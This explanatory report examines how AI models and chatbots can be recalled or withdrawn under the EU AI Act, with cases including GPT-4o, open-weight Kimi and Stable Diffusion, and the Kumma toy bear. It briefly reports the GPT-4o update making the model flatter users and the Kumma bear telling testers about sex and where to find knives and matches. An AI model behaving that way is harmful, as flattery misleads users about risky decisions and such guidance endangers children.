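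The agency had about 545 employees in 2024, and its latest budget request would pay for 459. The administration also wants to move the agency's work into the Department of Health and Human Services, which would need an act of Congress. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) and 138 other groups and stakeholders oppose the plan.

Although the CPSC is smaller, it announced a record number of recalls in 2025, up 28% on the year before. Its figures also show more than 88,250 requests to online marketplaces to take down listings, an increase of about half. Yet former staff fear the agency is weaker than ever, according to Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken*. Both accounts could be accurate, because the number of recalls announced doesn't show how many people stopped using the products.

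### Powers over general-purpose models

The AI Act gives the European Commission powers over the providers of general-purpose models, and the Commission exercises these powers through the AI Office. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes them as steps of increasing severity.

| Step | What the Commission can do | Publicly known use by early December 2026 |
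|---|---|---|
| Informal dialogue | Discuss how the provider assesses and reduces risks | Since August 2025 |
| Article 91 | Request documents and information | Requests from August 2026, more questions in November |
| Article 92 | Evaluate the model, with outside experts and access to source code if needed | None |
| Article 93(2) and (3) | Hold a structured dialogue and make the provider's commitments binding | None |
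| Article 93(1) | Request compliance, mitigation of a systemic risk, or the model's restriction, withdrawal or recall | None |
| Article 101 | Fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | None |

The European Commission says in its FAQ that it prefers to start with informal dialogue and use its formal powers only when dialogue isn't enough. Its first requests to AI developers covered copyright as well as safety and cybersecurity, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

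The Commission doesn't have to take the steps in order. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, it can request mitigation only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU. The next point, on restriction, withdrawal and recall, has no such condition. As written, the article could therefore allow the Commission to request a recall without evaluating the model, as long as the recall was necessary and appropriate. A court would probably still expect the Commission to explain why a milder measure wouldn't have been enough.

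The Commission also can't switch a model off itself. It has to ask the provider to do so and can fine a provider that refuses, but Article 93 sets no deadline. The Act defines recall of an AI system as getting the system back, taking it out of service or disabling its use, but it doesn't define recall of a model. Disabling a hosted model would be enough, but it isn't clear what a provider would have to achieve when thousands of people have downloaded the weights.

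After OpenAI's agent incidents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September 2026 that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In November, several non-profits, researchers and members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to support using every step, up to removal from the market (Uuk).

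A recall order still seems unlikely soon. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of gaining powers over large online platforms in 2023, but Christoph notes that none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. The Commission may also hesitate for political reasons. President Trump threatened the EU with tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Some models also aren't fully within the Commission's reach yet, because providers generally have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

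### Powers over chatbots and other systems

For most AI systems, national authorities follow a procedure much like the one for kettles. According to the European Commission's *Article 79* page, an authority with sufficient reason to think a system presents a risk must evaluate whether it complies with the Act. If it doesn't, the authority requires the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most, or less if the product's own law says so. Except in urgent cases, the company first gets at least ten working days to respond.

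If the company doesn't act, the authority can restrict or recall the system in its own country and must notify the Commission and the other member states. The measure counts as justified if nobody objects within three months, or within 30 days if the case concerns a banned practice. The other countries must then take suitable measures too.

This procedure depends on finding a breach of the Act, and a plain chatbot has few rules to break.

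The AI Office supervises the chatbots that developers build on their own models. In 2026 the European Union gave it the powers of a market surveillance authority over these systems. Under Article 75a, its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff, demand access to the system and order the company to keep data. Article 75b lets the AI Office make a company's commitments binding. Under Article 75c, it must send the company its preliminary findings before formally deciding that the company has broken the rules. Before it restricts, withdraws or recalls a system, it must also notify the national authority for that market.

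Article 75c adds a daily penalty for companies that don't comply, which the articles on models lack. The maximum appears to be 5% of average daily turnover. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion a year, that is

€20 billion / 365 × 0.05 ≈ €2.7 million

for each day of delay. The AI Office can therefore put more continuous pressure on the provider of a chatbot than on the provider of the model inside it, even when they are the same company. It doesn't appear to have used any of these powers to withdraw a system.

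### A hosted model: GPT-4o

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o much faster than a manufacturer could recall a kettle. It finished releasing the update, which made the model flatter its users, on 25 April 2025. Late on Sunday 27 April it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version. The restoration took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults.

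But restoring the old version didn't undo the advice people had received. Someone who had stopped taking a medicine because the chatbot praised the decision would still have needed to hear that the praise came from a faulty update. Product law requires a notice partly for this reason. A provider could send one to users whose conversations suggest they acted on such advice, although searching for those conversations would raise privacy questions.

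### Open weights: Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese developer Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, as Sebastian Raschka notes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* If the model turned out to have a dangerous fault, Moonshot could only take down its own files and stop running the model on its own servers.

If a company withdrew a model that people had already downloaded, copies would probably remain easy to find. This happened with an older image model, Stable Diffusion 1.5. The company Runway removed it from its Hugging Face page in August 2024, but other people had copies and uploaded them again.

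Withdrawal could still reduce the number of users. The largest open models need expensive servers, so many people use them through hosting companies, which authorities can identify and contact. Removing a model from these companies is similar to removing a dangerous kettle from shops while leaving the ones in people's kitchens. But kettle owners have no reason to want the fault, whereas someone who uses a model to attack computers would keep the old version because it was dangerous and ignore any corrected one.

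### A model in another company's toy: Kumma

In November 2025 the American consumer group PIRG reported on Kumma, a talking teddy bear made by the Singapore company FoloToy that ran on GPT-4o. The bear had discussed sex with testers and told them where to find knives and matches. In response to the report, and without an order from a safety authority, FoloToy suspended sales and OpenAI suspended the company's access to its models. FoloToy put the bear back on sale before the end of the month, after what it described as a week of review and testing.

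An AI developer that cuts off a toy company's access to its model can stop all of the company's toys from talking at once, which a supplier of physical parts could not do. This protects children quickly, but it leaves parents with a toy that no longer works. In the EU, the toy maker would owe them a remedy if it recalled the toy, but a small company might not be able to afford thousands of refunds. The cut-off may also be temporary, because the maker can connect the toy to another developer's model.

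The bear's quick return to sale is the more worrying part. When a kettle maker fixes a faulty handle, an authority can test the new one against the standard. There is no equivalent standard for what a toy bear may say to a child, and parents had to trust FoloToy's own account of its tests.

### When Italy blocked ChatGPT

Governments have so far blocked chatbots mainly under laws other than product safety law. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable there. OpenAI restored the service four weeks later, after adding an age check, clearer information about how it uses data and a way to object to that use.

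The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied how Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT affected more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for getting around such blocks rose significantly. The study suggests that individuals adapt quickly, partly by evading the ban, but companies today may depend on AI much more heavily than those programmers did.

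In January 2025 the same authority acted against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. DeepSeek had already published the weights of its main model, so people in Italy could still download the model or use it through other companies.

### When a withdrawal does harm

Hospitals and companies may not be able to wait four weeks. If a hospital loses a model it uses to summarise patient records, staff must do the work themselves, and some patients will wait longer. The hospital may no longer have enough staff to do this work.

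Medical device regulators already have to consider that withdrawing a product can harm the people who depend on it. In 2021 Philips recalled millions of breathing machines because their foam could break down and enter the airway. Patients who depended on a ventilator were told not to stop using it without speaking to a doctor, since going without could be more dangerous than the foam. An authority that orders a model withdrawn should compare the same risks for each important group of users, and might give hospitals several days to switch while cutting off everyone else immediately.

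Several milder measures are possible.

| Measure | When it fits | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Disable one function | The danger comes from a separate tool, such as payments or image editing | Users may find another way to the same result |
| Limit access | Trained users can handle the risk, as with tools for testing network security | Stolen accounts and dishonest customers |
| Return to an earlier version | An update caused the fault | Older faults, and tools that no longer work with the model |
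| Require human approval | The model makes rare but serious mistakes | Tired staff who approve everything |

In January 2026, xAI restricted Grok's ability to edit pictures of real people after users made large numbers of sexualised images. Reporters could still get Grok to produce some sexualised images weeks later. Disabling a function is more reliable when ordinary software controls that function, as with an agent's payment tool.

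Returning to an earlier version is usually the best emergency measure for a bad update. It doesn't help if the fault was there from the beginning, or if the provider discovers a dangerous capability that the old version shares.

### Preparing for a recall order

Article 93 doesn't specify what a provider has to prepare, and much of the work has to be done before anything goes wrong. The provider needs an earlier version of the model that it can restart, with its filters and instructions. It should regularly send a small share of real traffic to that version, because a backup unused for months may not work with current tools. The provider also needs enough computing capacity to switch all users at once, and someone with the authority to order the switch at any hour.

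Kettle makers print batch numbers on their products so they can identify faulty ones. A model provider also needs a record of which customers use which version, including those who reach the model through a cloud company or run it on their own servers. Many developers let business customers stay on a fixed version, so replacing the version in the public chatbot wouldn't protect those customers. Contracts could require them to switch within a set number of hours of a recall and to tell the provider in advance if lives depend on the service. Hospitals would also need a plan for working without the model.

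Agents are harder to stop safely than chatbots. An agent may be halfway through moving a company's files when the order to stop arrives, and it may hold passwords or have tasks running on other computers. The provider must be able to cancel those passwords and find the running tasks, then tell the customer what the agent had and hadn't finished.

A provider that withdraws a model should keep its weights and logs rather than delete them. Investigators need both to find out what went wrong, and the provider needs the logs to identify the people it should warn.

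The provider should then measure the result, as the CPSC does with its correction rate. If a service handles 10 million requests a day and 0.2% still reach the withdrawn version after 24 hours, 20,000 requests a day remain at risk. The AI Office could ask providers to run a yearly drill and report this figure.

None of this preparation would let a developer recall published weights. The developer can only reduce the risk beforehand, for instance by offering a new model on its own servers for several months and publishing the weights once users rarely find faults.
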